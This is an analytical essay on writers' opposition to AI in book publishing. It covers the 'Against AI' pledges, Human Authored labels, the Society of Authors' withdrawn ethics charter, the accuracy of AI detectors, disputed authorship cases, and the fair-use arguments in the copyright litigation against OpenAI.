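Much of the signatories' reasoning, however, rests on fears for editors' jobs and new writers' prospects, which even a licensed model would threaten. Robinson told Veltman that she wanted protection from "the competitive and labor-related threats of AI". The main complaint therefore seems to be replacement, although six of the seven pledges refer to stealing. Those references would have to be removed for the pledges to cover replacement by a licensed model.

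### The case for refusal

The signatories argue that literature is one person speaking to another. They write that AI models "cannot know what it is to be human", so no person is speaking to the reader in a generated book, however polished the prose.

The signatories say they drew on "the losses of our parents, the births of our children", but how much an author's experience matters to readers depends on the book. If two memoirs of a child's death had exactly the same words, but one was by the mother and the other was generated from a prompt, most readers would feel cheated by the second because nobody had lost a child. Fewer would mind if the books were locked-room mysteries. Novelists also write convincingly about things they have not experienced. The argument from experience is therefore most persuasive for memoir, poetry and fiction that readers value as testimony. It is weaker for books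 people read mainly for the plot, including some in genres where many of the signatories work.

Gabaret (2026), in *C’était ça ou ne pas créer ?*, asks why using AI should be incompatible with making art, given that critics have long contested the idea of the author as sole master of a work. The signatories could agree that the author is not sole master, since they call publishing "a collaborative art form", but they want all the collaborators to be human.

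The French writer Bertrand Leclair also sees literature as an act of reading and writing. Early in 2026 the French media made much of a prompted text that had supposedly equalled the work of a Goncourt prize winner, and Leclair (2026) replied in *Ce qu'écrire veut dire (au temps de l'IA)* that the coverage had lost sight of that act. But his fear is different, because he thinks AI threatens the publishing industry, which concentrates on stories to be told, and leaves the need for literature intact. This may not reassure writers who depend on that industry for their income.

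Even someone who accepts the argument from human communication might conclude only that publishers should tell readers when a machine wrote a book. Refusing to print the book requires a further reason, and the signatories point to the low cost of AI writing, which they say "feels cheap because it is cheap". Suppose a publisher keeps £3 from each copy of a romance after printing, distribution and the bookshop's share. If it pays the author an advance of £8,000 and sells 4,000 copies, it makes £4,000. A machine-made romance with no advance would earn the same from 1,334 copies, so the publisher would make more from it even if more than half the readers stayed away. A publisher that refused such books would also have higher costs than rivals that accepted them, which is a good reason to ask all publishers at once.

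Publishers have a commercial reason to be cautious about machine-written books. US copyright protects only human authorship, so a rival could reprint a romance written entirely by a machine without paying anyone.

The signatories also feel a duty to "make more space for those new writers out there honing their craft". If cheap machine-made books did displace human ones, newcomers would probably suffer first, because publishers take a bigger risk on a first novel than on a book by Hoover, whose readers want her work in particular. Guillory made a similar point about junior staff, saying that overworked editors already have too little time to mentor assistants and that publishers want to give some of the work to AI when they should be employing more people. These predictions are reasonable, but the signatories offer no figures for the harm to new writers or junior staff.

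Some of the pressure on publishing staff predates AI. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous workers. One said that large teams had shrunk to five or six people doing "double or triple the number of books", and some staff had reluctantly tried AI to cope. A ban on AI without new hiring would leave them with the same workload.

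According to the signatories, cheaper AI voices have already sidelined audiobook narrators. Veltman notes that many authors earn extra money by reading their own books, so they can lose income too. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, had recently announced a partnership with publishers to expand AI narration and translation. Its chief executive, Bob Carrigan, said it would bring listeners books that "might otherwise never reach their ears". That is plausible for books that sell too few copies to cover a narrator's fee, and the seventh pledge could cost their authors some income. But a publisher with a cheap option for its slow sellers will be tempted to use it for books whose sales would have covered the fee.

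### Objections and replies

Publishers could leave the choice to readers. Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) describes consumers as more averse to AI-generated content in creative industries such as publishing. Jane Friedman told the programme that publishers and agents are privately trying to work out how much AI assistance would make them "lose more money than we stand to make". A ban seems unnecessary if readers dislike machine-made books, and it would deprive any who like them of something they want.

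Readers who dislike machine-made books can avoid them only if they know which books those are. The signatories address this with the words "openly or secretly" and the pledge about invented authors. But clear labels would also prevent secrecy, and they would leave readers free to choose. If books are honestly labeled, the case for refusing to publish them has to rest on the harm to writers and staff, and readers may reasonably disagree about how much choice to give up to protect them.

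A more practical difficulty is that the pledges would not cover self-published books. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that more than 4 million books were released in the United States in 2025, up 33 percent on the previous year, and that 3.5 million of them were self-published. Even if every traditional publisher took the pledges, they would apply to only about one new title in eight.

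Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist, says she has published 371 titles since February 2025, more than one every two days. Several AI models write her first drafts, according to Loupia's *En pleine polémique autour de Thélyson Orélien* (2026). Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) reports that Hart publishes the books herself for Amazon's Kindle, where she says the algorithm favours authors who release a new one at least every month. Because she publishes them herself, a pledge by Penguin Random House would not affect her. Friedman, in *Authors ask publishers to stand with them against AI*, doubts that blanket bans will save the industry or that the biggest publishers will adopt them.

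A count of titles exaggerates the problem, though, because most self-published books sell few copies, while the large publishers dominate bookshops, reviews and prizes. Keeping machine-made books out of all three could preserve a substantial market for human writers. This would help literary novelists most, since they depend on that market, and self-published romance authors least, since they compete with Hart directly.

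Checking how an author wrote a book is also difficult. The usual safeguard is trust in the author, as the title of RTL's *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* (2026) indicates. In September 2026 the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien was suspected of using AI to write *C'était ça ou mourir*, one of the autumn's bestsellers in France. On 21 October his Quebec publisher, Boréal, announced that it had evidence of AI use and broke with him. Its evidence was traces in the metadata of the novel's files, according to *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026). Orélien denies using AI, and Gabaret notes that his supporters saw racism in the attacks on him.

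American publishers have also acted on uncertain evidence. Minotaur, part of Macmillan, cancelled a $2.4 million contract for an unpublished novel after detection software raised suspicions and the publisher could not verify the manuscript's authenticity, according to OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026). Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl*, although University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how it was written. Writeo's *Publishing Cancelled a Novel Over AI* reports that Hachette's chief executive, David Shelley, later said he did not want a "culture of suspicion or disbelief in authors".

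A publisher that relied on detection software could end an honest writer's career. But only the first pledge and the clause about pseudonyms require a publisher to find out what an author did in private. The others cover things the publisher already knows, such as whether it has invented an author, generated a cover, replaced a copy-editor or used a synthetic narrator.

Some writers want AI tools. Hart defends her method and says she knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters, so readers of commercial fiction have long bought books that the named author did not write. The difference for writers' livelihoods is that ghostwriters are paid writers. Less extensive use of AI may be common. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Publishing and Artificial Intelligence* reports that around 60 percent of authors use it at least for support, in a market where 70,409 titles were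 published in 2025.

Taken literally, the first pledge would exclude a novel whose author had asked ChatGPT for a character's surname. The signatories probably mean something narrower, since they speak elsewhere of books "created by machines", but they do not say how much AI help they would accept. Writers' organisations have struggled to explain their own positions. Before the Society of Authors withdrew from its charter, its chief executive had to issue a statement clarifying the society's position on generative AI, The Bookseller reported.

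### Contract clauses, boycotts and a staff letter

Authors have also tried to get some of these protections through their contracts. Guillory said in July 2025 that many authors had told her about clauses requiring real people to work on their books. Agents told WIRED in 2026 that they feared publishers would paste manuscripts into AI tools, so they had added clauses saying "this material can't be run through an LLM".

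The Authors Guild asks publishers to get authors' written permission before anyone uploads their work to an AI system, and to make sure nobody uses the work for training. It offers a contract clause that authors can propose. In *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract*, Friedman had not heard of anyone getting a publisher to accept it and doubted that any clause could control what individual employees do. She also quotes a clause that Penguin Random House reportedly introduced in 2024, which lets the company use a book with AI tools in its normal operations, but not to generate new published works "in the style of the Work". That is much less than the signatories of *Against AI* want, because Penguin Random House could still publish a machine-written thriller if it had not used the book to imitate its author's style.

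In June 2026 about 150 French public figures called for a boycott of generative AI itself. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the novelist Hervé Le Tellier, the comics artist Enki Bilal and the former culture minister Françoise Nyssen, as well as lawyers and elected politicians. According to Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal* (2026), they did not want to wait for legislators to build "digues" (dykes) against the technology. They worried about its effects on people's thinking and about emotional dependence. 20 Minutes' *Plus d’une centaine de personnalités appellent à boycotter l’IA générative* (2026) quotes their fear of a "marginalisation" of human beings.

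The call is broader than the American letter but probably gives writers less leverage. Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) argues that a boycott has limited effect on companies that adopt AI in their own operations, and that opponents will need other means, such as law and regulation. Readers who give up ChatGPT don't stop a publisher from using it, but a bestselling novelist can put pressure on that publisher by refusing to sell it her next book.

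Publishing staff have also begun to make demands. In autumn 2026 employees of Simon & Schuster gathered signatures on an open letter to their chief executive, Greg Greeley, after learning of a trial of Skan AI, software that analyses how people work. They expressed "strong opposition" and asked the company to commit to keeping Skan AI "or other similar software" out of its workflows. Many feared that managers would use it to monitor them and then automate their jobs, WIRED reported. Greeley replied that the company had not decided to use it. The staff's demand was close to the fourth pledge and, like that pledge, did not depend on whether anyone had stolen the software's training data.

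Bestselling novelists told WIRED that publishers' use of AI had made them consider leaving traditional publishing, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. One had found invented quotations from their novel in the publisher's marketing copy. Another asked why authors needed a publisher if it was going to "outsource everything to a machine". Authors with a large following have some bargaining power because they could leave. But if they self-published, they would compete in the same market where Hart already releases several books a week.

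## AI as an aid to writers, and where it becomes a replacement

*Against AI* leaves open how much help a writer may take from AI before the book stops being the writer's own. Writers' organisations have since tried to settle this, usually by separating AI-assisted text, which a person wrote with some help from AI, from AI-generated text, whose wording came mainly from a model. Almost every writers' organisation objects to a novel generated from a single prompt, but hardly anyone minds a spellchecker. Most disputes concern the uses in between, such as outlining and editing. These uses also affect other people, because a tool that helps a novelist may be doing a job that an editor or translator used to be paid for.

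### Uses that writers accept

Writers spend much of their working time on things other than writing. Self-published authors in particular have to write sales copy, send newsletters and keep accounts, and few earn enough to hire help. Friedman (2026), in *How I’ve Used AI to Improve My Writing Business*, describes using AI for some of the work of running a business. Friedman had just come from Author Nation, an authors' conference, where most of the discussion was about how AI could support authors' business goals despite "the original sin of training". Friedman does not think every writer should use AI, but considers bans and shaming unproductive. Friedman thinks writers who understand the technology will have more influence over how other people use it.

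Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026) includes a checklist that a ghostwriter and a client can use to agree in advance on what AI may do. The "assistive" uses include summarising audio recordings, suggesting words and searching source material. For a ghostwriter with 30 hours of interviews, the summaries alone could save days. The checklist puts outlines, titles and first drafts in a separate list of "generative" uses.

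AI can also help people who would otherwise struggle to write. A novelist who cannot type for long can dictate a chapter and have software transcribe it and remove the false starts. A novelist working in a second language can ask a model whether a phrase sounds natural. A human assistant could do both jobs, but many writers cannot afford one.

Surveys differ on how many authors use AI. In the University of Padua's survey, 60 percent did, including those who used it only for support. In the University of Cambridge's survey of British novelists, about a third did, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. "Using AI" can mean anything from checking a date to drafting a chapter, so neither figure shows how many books contain AI-generated text.

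Using AI for research, which nearly every set of rules allows, can introduce errors that mislead readers even when a person writes the text. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports that the New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book about AI's effects on truth. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and called them accidental.

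Some writers reject all these uses because companies trained the models on books without permission. The Authors Guild says this is true of every major commercial model. A novelist who pays for a chatbot may therefore be funding a company she signed a letter against. The objection is serious, but it applies as much to looking up a date as to generating a chapter, so it can't be used to tell help from replacement.

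### The rules for authors

The Authors Guild first published advice on using AI in February 2024 and updated it in May 2026. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Updated AI Best Practices for Writers* (2026) quotes the Guild as calling the advice "guidelines, not rules". The update added a section on legal and professional risks and another that sorts uses of AI by the concerns they raise. It also covers using AI as a sounding board and fine-tuning a model on one's own books.

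The Authors Guild had set out its limits on AI use shortly before, in *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*. The Guild says anyone who claims to be the author of a book should have written its words. Using AI for research and outlining is generally acceptable, provided authors put any ideas they take from it into their own words. They must tell their publisher if the manuscript contains AI-generated text, characters or plot. The Guild's earlier guidance, *AI Best Practices for Authors*, was less strict. It asked for disclosure only if the amount of AI-generated material was "appreciable", and not for brainstorming or copy-editing. But it also asked authors to tell readers if they had followed a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters.

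These are guidelines, but an author who ignores them may break a contract. In a standard publishing contract, the author promises that the text is original, which the Guild takes to mean written by a human. If an author hides more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text, the publisher may be entitled to end the contract. The Guild thinks an entirely AI-generated plot might also break the promise.

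In 2026 the Authors Guild proposed contract clauses that would explicitly require authors to disclose any AI-generated text and keep it to a minimum, and would bar publishers from requiring authors to use AI. Kill Zone Blog (2026) reproduces part of the wording, which gives the limit as "[a de minimis/5%]", apparently so that the two sides can choose one. "De minimis" is a legal term for an amount too small to matter. Five percent of a 100,000-word novel is 5,000 words, enough for a chapter.

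The Guild also runs a certification scheme, Human Authored, whose logo authors can put on their books. It launched the scheme for members in 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. Non-members pay $10 a title, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The Guild says that to use the logo, an author registers each title separately and attests that it contains at most a minimal amount of AI-generated text.

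The Authors Guild at first allowed certified authors to use AI for brainstorming and outlining, which Literary Hub's writer found disappointing. The Guild later removed those words, conceding in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that they could cover detailed outlines that replace human creativity. Under the new definition, humans must have written the whole text, except for a trivial amount "generated or modified" by AI, for instance in spell-checking. Because the definition covers only the text, an author who wrote every sentence from an AI outline could argue that the book still qualifies, even though the Guild changed the wording because of such cases.

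Britain's Society of Authors launched a Human Authored label in March 2026, developed with the Guild. Registration is free, and authors can put the label on the back cover, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026). The society called the label a "sticking plaster" to use until AI-generated books are labelled, in a statement quoted by the Guardian and reproduced by Currier (2026). In November the Writers' Union of Canada opened the scheme to its almost 3,000 members. *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), published by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports that the Canadian version allows AI for research and outlining. It also reports that Austrian publishers decided an "AI-free" sticker would be impractical and chose to add a duty of disclosure to their standard contract.

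American screenwriters have had binding rules since 2023, when the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, won them in its contract with the studios. ScriptShield's *AI and Your Work* lists the main terms:

- AI is not a writer, cannot receive a writing credit and cannot produce "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers.
- A writer may use AI, subject to the company's policy, but a studio cannot require it.
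- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material must disclose that AI generated it.

The first of these terms protects writers' pay as well as their credits. Without it, a studio could generate a script, call it the first draft and hire a writer at a lower rate to revise it. The contract also requires studios to meet with the union about their plans for AI. The union reported in its magazine, Written By, that it had met with every major studio and found no evidence that they were generating scripts or asking writers to work on AI-generated ones. But the union might easily miss such use if a studio kept it secret.

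Copyright law also gives authors a financial reason to write their own words. Jane Friedman's *AI and Publishing* explains that the US Copyright Office does not regard writing a prompt as authorship. Authors can use AI to research, outline or edit without losing copyright in their own writing, but copyright does not protect any new wording the AI contributes. The Authors Guild warns that an author who knowingly conceals AI-generated text when registering a book may be committing fraud on the Copyright Office.

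### One novel under six sets of rules

Suppose a novelist is writing a 100,000-word romance. She asks a model for a plot outline and follows it. With most of the book finished, she asks for a line edit, which improves the style sentence by sentence, and accepts changes that replace 6% of the words. Finally, short of time, she has the model draft a 4,000-word chapter and uses it almost unchanged. The Writers Guild's terms would apply only if she were writing a script for a studio, so that row covers the same three steps in a screenplay.

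| Rules | Plot outline | Line edit | Drafted chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild guidance | Outlining is acceptable, but she must disclose a plot the AI invented | Acceptable as copy-editing, but new sentences may count as AI-generated text | Advised against; she must disclose it |
| Guild's contract clause | No limit | Over a 5 percent limit, if replaced words count | Under a 5 percent limit, but more than minimal |
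| Human Authored (US) | Unclear | Disqualifies the book | Disqualifies the book |
| Writers Guild contract, 2023 | Allowed if the studio's policy permits | Allowed if the studio's policy permits | Does not count as literary material |
| US copyright | No effect on her own text | Her words keep their protection; the AI's do not | No protection for the AI's wording |
| Amazon's self-publishing terms | No disclosure, since none of the outline appears in the book | No disclosure | Disclosure, even after heavy editing |

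Her line edit puts about 6,000 machine-chosen words in the book, more than the chapter does. A contract that capped AI-generated text at 5 percent could therefore allow the chapter and forbid the edit. Amazon's terms, as the Authors Guild describes them, would require her to disclose the chapter but not the edit, because they exempt AI that edits or refines text an author wrote. Most readers would probably agree with Amazon that the chapter is more serious, since the novelist decided what every edited sentence should say and had no such role in the chapter.

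The organisations disagree most about using AI to outline. Gotham Ghostwriters classes it as generative and the Canadian union as assistive, while the Authors Guild once expressly allowed it but now leaves it out of its definition. How much the author takes from the outline matters more than which label it gets. An author who asks for ten possible endings, rejects nine and changes the tenth has done most of the inventing herself. But if she follows a model's forty-page plan scene by scene, the model has supplied much of what readers of commercial romance pay for, even though she wrote every word.

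### Words, pay, jobs and disclosure

Copyright law and the Human Authored mark both depend mainly on who chose the words. That question is the best test of whether an author is honestly claiming a book, and the author can usually answer it. But it doesn't match writers' economic complaints well, since few writers' organisations object to a celebrity memoir in which a ghostwriter chose nearly all the words.

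Asking who gets paid explains why ghostwriting seems acceptable, but it reverses the usual ranking of the novelist's three uses of AI. If she would otherwise have drafted the chapter herself, using AI to draft it takes no fee from another writer. But if she would have paid a freelance editor £1,500 to line edit the novel, using AI instead costs the editor that fee, even though most of the rules are more lenient about editing than about drafting.

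Many authors could never have paid £1,500 for an editor. If ten self-published novelists use AI to edit their books and only three would have hired someone, editors lose £4,500 and the other seven novelists get an edit they would otherwise have gone without. An estimate of the harm to editors should therefore count three lost jobs, rather than ten or none. The loss is clearer when an established publisher uses AI instead of an editor, because the publisher was already paying for the work.

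The Authors Guild also treats publishers more strictly than authors. In April 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers not to edit manuscripts with AI beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, saying that AI edits could put machine-made text into an author's work. As a side effect, the rule would protect the jobs of editors at publishing houses, but not those of freelancers whose clients use AI themselves.

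Translators face the same problem more acutely, because they write every word that a foreign reader sees. An English novelist with no German publisher may see AI translation as help in reaching new readers, but it takes over a German translator's whole job. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Contract Clause Changes to Account for AI* describes earlier Guild clauses under which a publisher would need the author's written consent for AI translation, narration or cover art. These clauses let the author decide whether the translator gets the work, and the author may profit from allowing AI translation. The Guild, which represents translators as well as authors, can only encourage authors to keep hiring them "whenever possible".

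Some publishers have refused to ban AI translation outright but let authors approve the translator, cover designer and narrator, according to the Guild's earlier guidance. Authors can use that power to insist on a human translator.

Disclosing that AI drafted a chapter lets readers decide whether to buy the book, but an editor or translator replaced by AI is still out of work. Disclosure to readers has also been incomplete. The Guild noted in its earlier guidance that Amazon collected declarations of AI use from self-publishing authors without showing them to customers. The Human Authored mark covers only a book's text, so a certified novel could have an AI-generated cover and an AI narrator.

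A book can be free of AI-generated text even if AI replaced people who would have worked on it. A novelist could write every word herself, earn the human-authored mark and still have used AI in place of a designer, a narrator and three translators. Another could use AI to generate a chapter that nobody else would have been paid to write. Rules about AI-generated text protect readers from deception and authors from losing their copyright, but protecting livelihoods takes rules about hiring, such as the pledge on staff in *Against AI* or the Writers Guild's terms.

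### The charter of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Society of Authors launched the *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, a set of standards for organisations that hire and publish writers. Publishers, agents, producers and prize bodies could sign it through a form on the Society's website. The announcement, *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026), listed as partners the Creators' Rights Alliance, the Authors Guild and the authors' organisations of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier supported the charter, which Chevalier called "a step in the right direction towards transparency".

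Signatories made four general commitments. They would promote "responsible and ethical" use of generative AI, follow good practice including UNESCO's principles for AI ethics, use AI for good purposes such as widening access, and work "mindfully" in relation to jobs and the environment. They also promised some practical steps:

- train their staff and assess the risks of each use of AI, including its effect on creators;
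- publish a policy explaining when they use it;
- get consent before using a creator's work to train a generative model or to create a new work from it;
- disclose AI-generated content that forms a material part of a published work, and expect creators to do the same;
- prefer AI services whose developers license their training data, where "viable alternatives" exist.

Many members reacted angrily on the social network Bluesky. The next day the society's chief executive, Ganley (2026), apologised in *CEO Blog* for having "clearly failed to communicate its purpose" and wrote that the society still opposed generative AI. Ganley wrote that there could "never be any truly ethical use" of it because of unlicensed training, environmental damage and harm to disempowered communities. But Ganley added that more publishing organisations were using it, some "in the shadows", and that the society wanted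 them to state publicly where and how.

The romance novelist K. J. Charles found this contradictory in an open reply on 16 October, *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*. Charles agreed with Ganley that no use was truly ethical, and pointed out that the charter treated ethical use as possible. Charles also objected that the authors' organisations had apparently signed without consulting their members. Charles wrote that the charter would let publishers claim the society's approval "without checks, without safeguards", display a badge and carry on as before. Charles argued that a statement of principles would not change the minds of publishers who use AI to cut staff, because they already know they are putting people out of work.

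Charles was right about enforcement. The charter gave nobody the job of checking on signatories and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Its language about jobs was also weak. Signatories would "prioritise" uses that support human creativity over those that displace it, which would not stop a publisher from dismissing its copy-editors after a risk assessment. *Against AI*, by contrast, has a flat promise not to replace employees.

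But Charles went too far in writing that the charter set no "required action". Signatories had to publish a policy and get consent before training a model on an author's work. Anyone can check whether a publisher's website has a policy, and an author could quote that policy when negotiating a contract or complaining about a breach. This gain would be modest and would depend on publishers signing. The early list of seven signatories included the publisher Alma Books and three authors' organisations besides the Society of Authors, but not the Authors Guild, which the society had named as a partner.

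The charter's title caused much of the damage. In the text, signatories accepted that "truly ethical" AI would depend on fixing problems such as unlicensed training, which is close to Ganley's position. But a publisher could have advertised itself as a signatory of an ethical AI charter, and few readers would have looked up the qualification. The charter could have asked for much the same conduct under a title such as "Charter on Disclosing AI Use" without appearing to approve of AI use. The Society of Authors seemed to recognise this afterwards. Its *AI Charter feedback form* asked members whether a charter had any value in principle, and suggested removing "ethical" from the title and replacing "promote".

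On 21 October, a week after the launch, the society withdrew. Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, said this was to allow time to listen to members, and The Bookseller attributed the decision to the backlash. Ganley promised to take members' views back to the other organisations behind the charter, according to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026). The society put the next steps on the agenda of its annual general meeting on 19 November.

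The society's failure to consult its members probably mattered as much as the charter's wording. A members' vote had backed its 2024 letter to AI companies, but it held no vote on the charter. Members who opposed all use of AI learned from social media that their organisation had set conditions for it.

### How reliable AI detectors are

The charter and the Guild's contract clauses depend on authors being truthful about whether they used AI. A publisher who doubts an author may run the manuscript through a detector, a model trained to recognise statistical patterns in AI-generated text, such as sentence rhythm and predictable word choices. Experienced writers often produce similar patterns, because language models learned from polished human prose.

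The Authors Guild tested five AI detectors on ten articles it had published in 2022 or earlier. Each detector's score is the percentage of the text it marked as AI-written. AI writing tools were not yet widely available when the articles were published, so a reliable detector should have scored each one near zero.

| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score | Articles scored above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
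| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 0 of 10 |
| ZeroGPT | 5% | 76% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

Sidekicker.ai was useless on these articles, and ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66 percent. The other three detectors' good results are less conclusive because the test used only ten articles. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of classifying all ten correctly. The articles were also all news items from one organisation, and a detector might do worse on a novel written in dialect or in a deliberately plain style. The Guild did not test how much AI-generated text the detectors would miss.

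A publisher that runs even a good AI detector on every submission will wrongly flag some honest writers. Suppose it receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector catches 90 of those but also flags 1 percent of the 900 written by people. Of the 99 flagged manuscripts, 9, or one in eleven, were written by people. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human manuscripts, that rises to 45 of 135, or one in three.

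Detectors' mistakes may also affect some writers more than others. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI was most definitely used in writing this article* (2023) warned that detectors were more likely to flag people writing in English as an additional language. Detectors have changed a great deal since 2023, and the Guild's test has no bearing on this question. If the bias persists, some of the writers with the best reasons to use AI for help with their English would also be the most likely to be falsely accused, whether or not they had used it.

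Fear of AI detectors is already affecting how people write. DIY MFA's *Should Writers Use AI?* (2026) describes writers running their own work through detectors and finding it labeled AI-written. Some authors told the Guild that they had changed their style to sound less like AI.

### *Shy Girl* and other accusations

Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* had been on sale in Britain since autumn 2025, and Hachette planned to publish it in the United States in April 2026. After readers alleged online that AI had written it, a New York Times reporter approached Hachette with evidence. Later that day Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, citing "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". The Authors Guild, which recounts these events, asked what the review had involved and whether Ballard had been able to respond.

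Ballard told the Times that she had not used AI to write the novel, but that someone she hired to edit it had. If that is true, the case of *Shy Girl* resembles the line edit in the worked example, except that a freelancer used the tool. Ballard might then have signed a promise of originality without knowing that it was false. Authors can reduce this risk by having freelance editors agree in writing not to use AI, but they would still find it hard to check whether the editors had complied.

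In 2026 readers also questioned "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, one of five winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, after Pangram scored it as 100 percent AI-generated. Granta, which published the story, and the Commonwealth Foundation both stood by it and noted that detectors are imperfect. The foundation also said it was reviewing its selection process. Pangram made no mistakes in the Guild's small test, so its score deserves more attention than one from ZeroGPT, but it cannot show how Nazir wrote the story.

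Some accusations rest on stronger evidence than others. In Rosenbaum's case, anyone could compare the quotations with their supposed sources, and Rosenbaum admitted the errors. The metadata that Boréal cited against Thélyson Orélien might show that someone used an AI tool, but not necessarily how much of the novel the tool wrote. Orélien denies using AI. A detector score is weaker evidence still, because neither the author nor the publisher can check how the detector produced it, but suspicions raised by a detector led Minotaur to cancel a novel.

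The Authors Guild wants publishers to disclose their methods, give accused authors a full opportunity to defend themselves and never cancel a book based only on accusations or detector scores. It considers such a cancellation a breach of contract, though that would depend on the contract's terms. In October 2026 it published separate advice, *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, which notes that publishers had already cancelled several books.

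The University of Chicago Press' *AI Guidelines*, revised on 21 October, come closer to what the Guild wants. The press may run a manuscript through a detector, but its editors weigh the result alongside the author's disclosure and their own judgement of the work. Its contract bars the detector's supplier from keeping the manuscript or training models on it. An accused author still needs a way to answer, such as dated drafts, notes and correspondence with an editor, which can show a book developing over months, although someone determined to cheat could produce drafts with AI too.

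## The case that training on books needs no permission

AI companies say they don't need permission to train a model on a book, though the writers who signed the letters assume they do. Some organisations that don't sell models agree with the companies, including the Authors Alliance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Both sides explained their reasons at length in autumn 2026, in a group of New York lawsuits that the Authors Guild, the New York Times and others had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

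In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, in which people outside a case advise the court. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), a post for the Authors Alliance, says that 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither.

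### Who defends unlicensed training

OpenAI and Microsoft could owe billions of dollars if they lose. The AI image and video companies Midjourney and Runway filed briefs supporting them, as did trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Progress represents companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the technology blog Disconnect. The US government also sided with OpenAI in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), citing national security and its policy of American "global AI dominance".

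The Authors Alliance, EFF, the consumer group Public Knowledge and two library associations also backed the defendants. EFF's sympathies are more divided than OpenAI's. EFF accepts that creators "have a legitimate gripe" but considers broader copyright the wrong remedy. It sometimes works with the industry, as in the joint *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in another copyright case about language models.

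The number of briefs is a poor measure of support. Trade bodies for publishers, newspapers and record companies filed several of the 29, alongside the writers' organisation PEN America and the screenwriters' unions. Some nominally neutral briefs also favour one side's arguments. The law professor Matthew Sag formally supports neither party in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) but argues that training is highly transformative. Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers and writers, said it wanted no particular outcome but argued that training licences are workable.

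### Facts and patterns

Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, and according to OpenAI (2026), training extracts only unprotected material of this kind, which it calls "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns". If both premises are true, the model keeps nothing from a novel that the novelist's copyright protects.

OpenAI supports the second premise by noting that its engineers measure progress during training by testing how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. A model that had only memorised its books would do badly on this test, so a good score shows that the model has learned general patterns, though it may also have memorised some passages.

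OpenAI therefore also gives evidence about what ChatGPT outputs. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found exact or near-exact copies of text from the plaintiffs' books in about 14 of them, or 0.00007 percent. The plaintiffs' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts designed to extract passages and succeeded 0.53 percent of the time. The longest passage extracted was 1,899 words from George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 percent of the novel. These figures are good evidence that readers do not use ChatGPT to get free copies of novels, but weaker evidence about what the model contains, because most people never ask for a novel and OpenAI tries to block answers that reproduce one.

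The campaigners reply that the patterns a model learns include the writing itself. In the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that training encodes "word choice, syntax, turns of phrase, characters" and other protected elements. The Association of American Publishers had made a similar argument against Meta, that a model stores "authors' words themselves", according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Files Amicus Brief in Meta AI Copyright Case* (2025).

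Some of what a model learns from fiction is plainly free for anyone to use, such as ending a chapter on an unanswered question. A detailed character like George R. R. Martin's Tyrion Lannister is closer to protected expression. The disagreement is partly about how much of a model's skill consists of free techniques and how much of protected expression, which nobody can determine by examining its weights.

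Even if a model kept only patterns, the company that trained it would still have copied whole books to find them. A person who learns from a library book makes no copy, so the comparison with human learning cannot justify the company's copying. OpenAI needs fair use to defend that copying, and it cites a 1992 decision in favour of a games company that had copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games.

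### A new purpose

OpenAI also argues that its use was transformative, because authors wrote their books for people to read, while OpenAI copied them to build software that can interpret and produce language. It concludes that the copying was fair. Two California judges have agreed that training on books is transformative.

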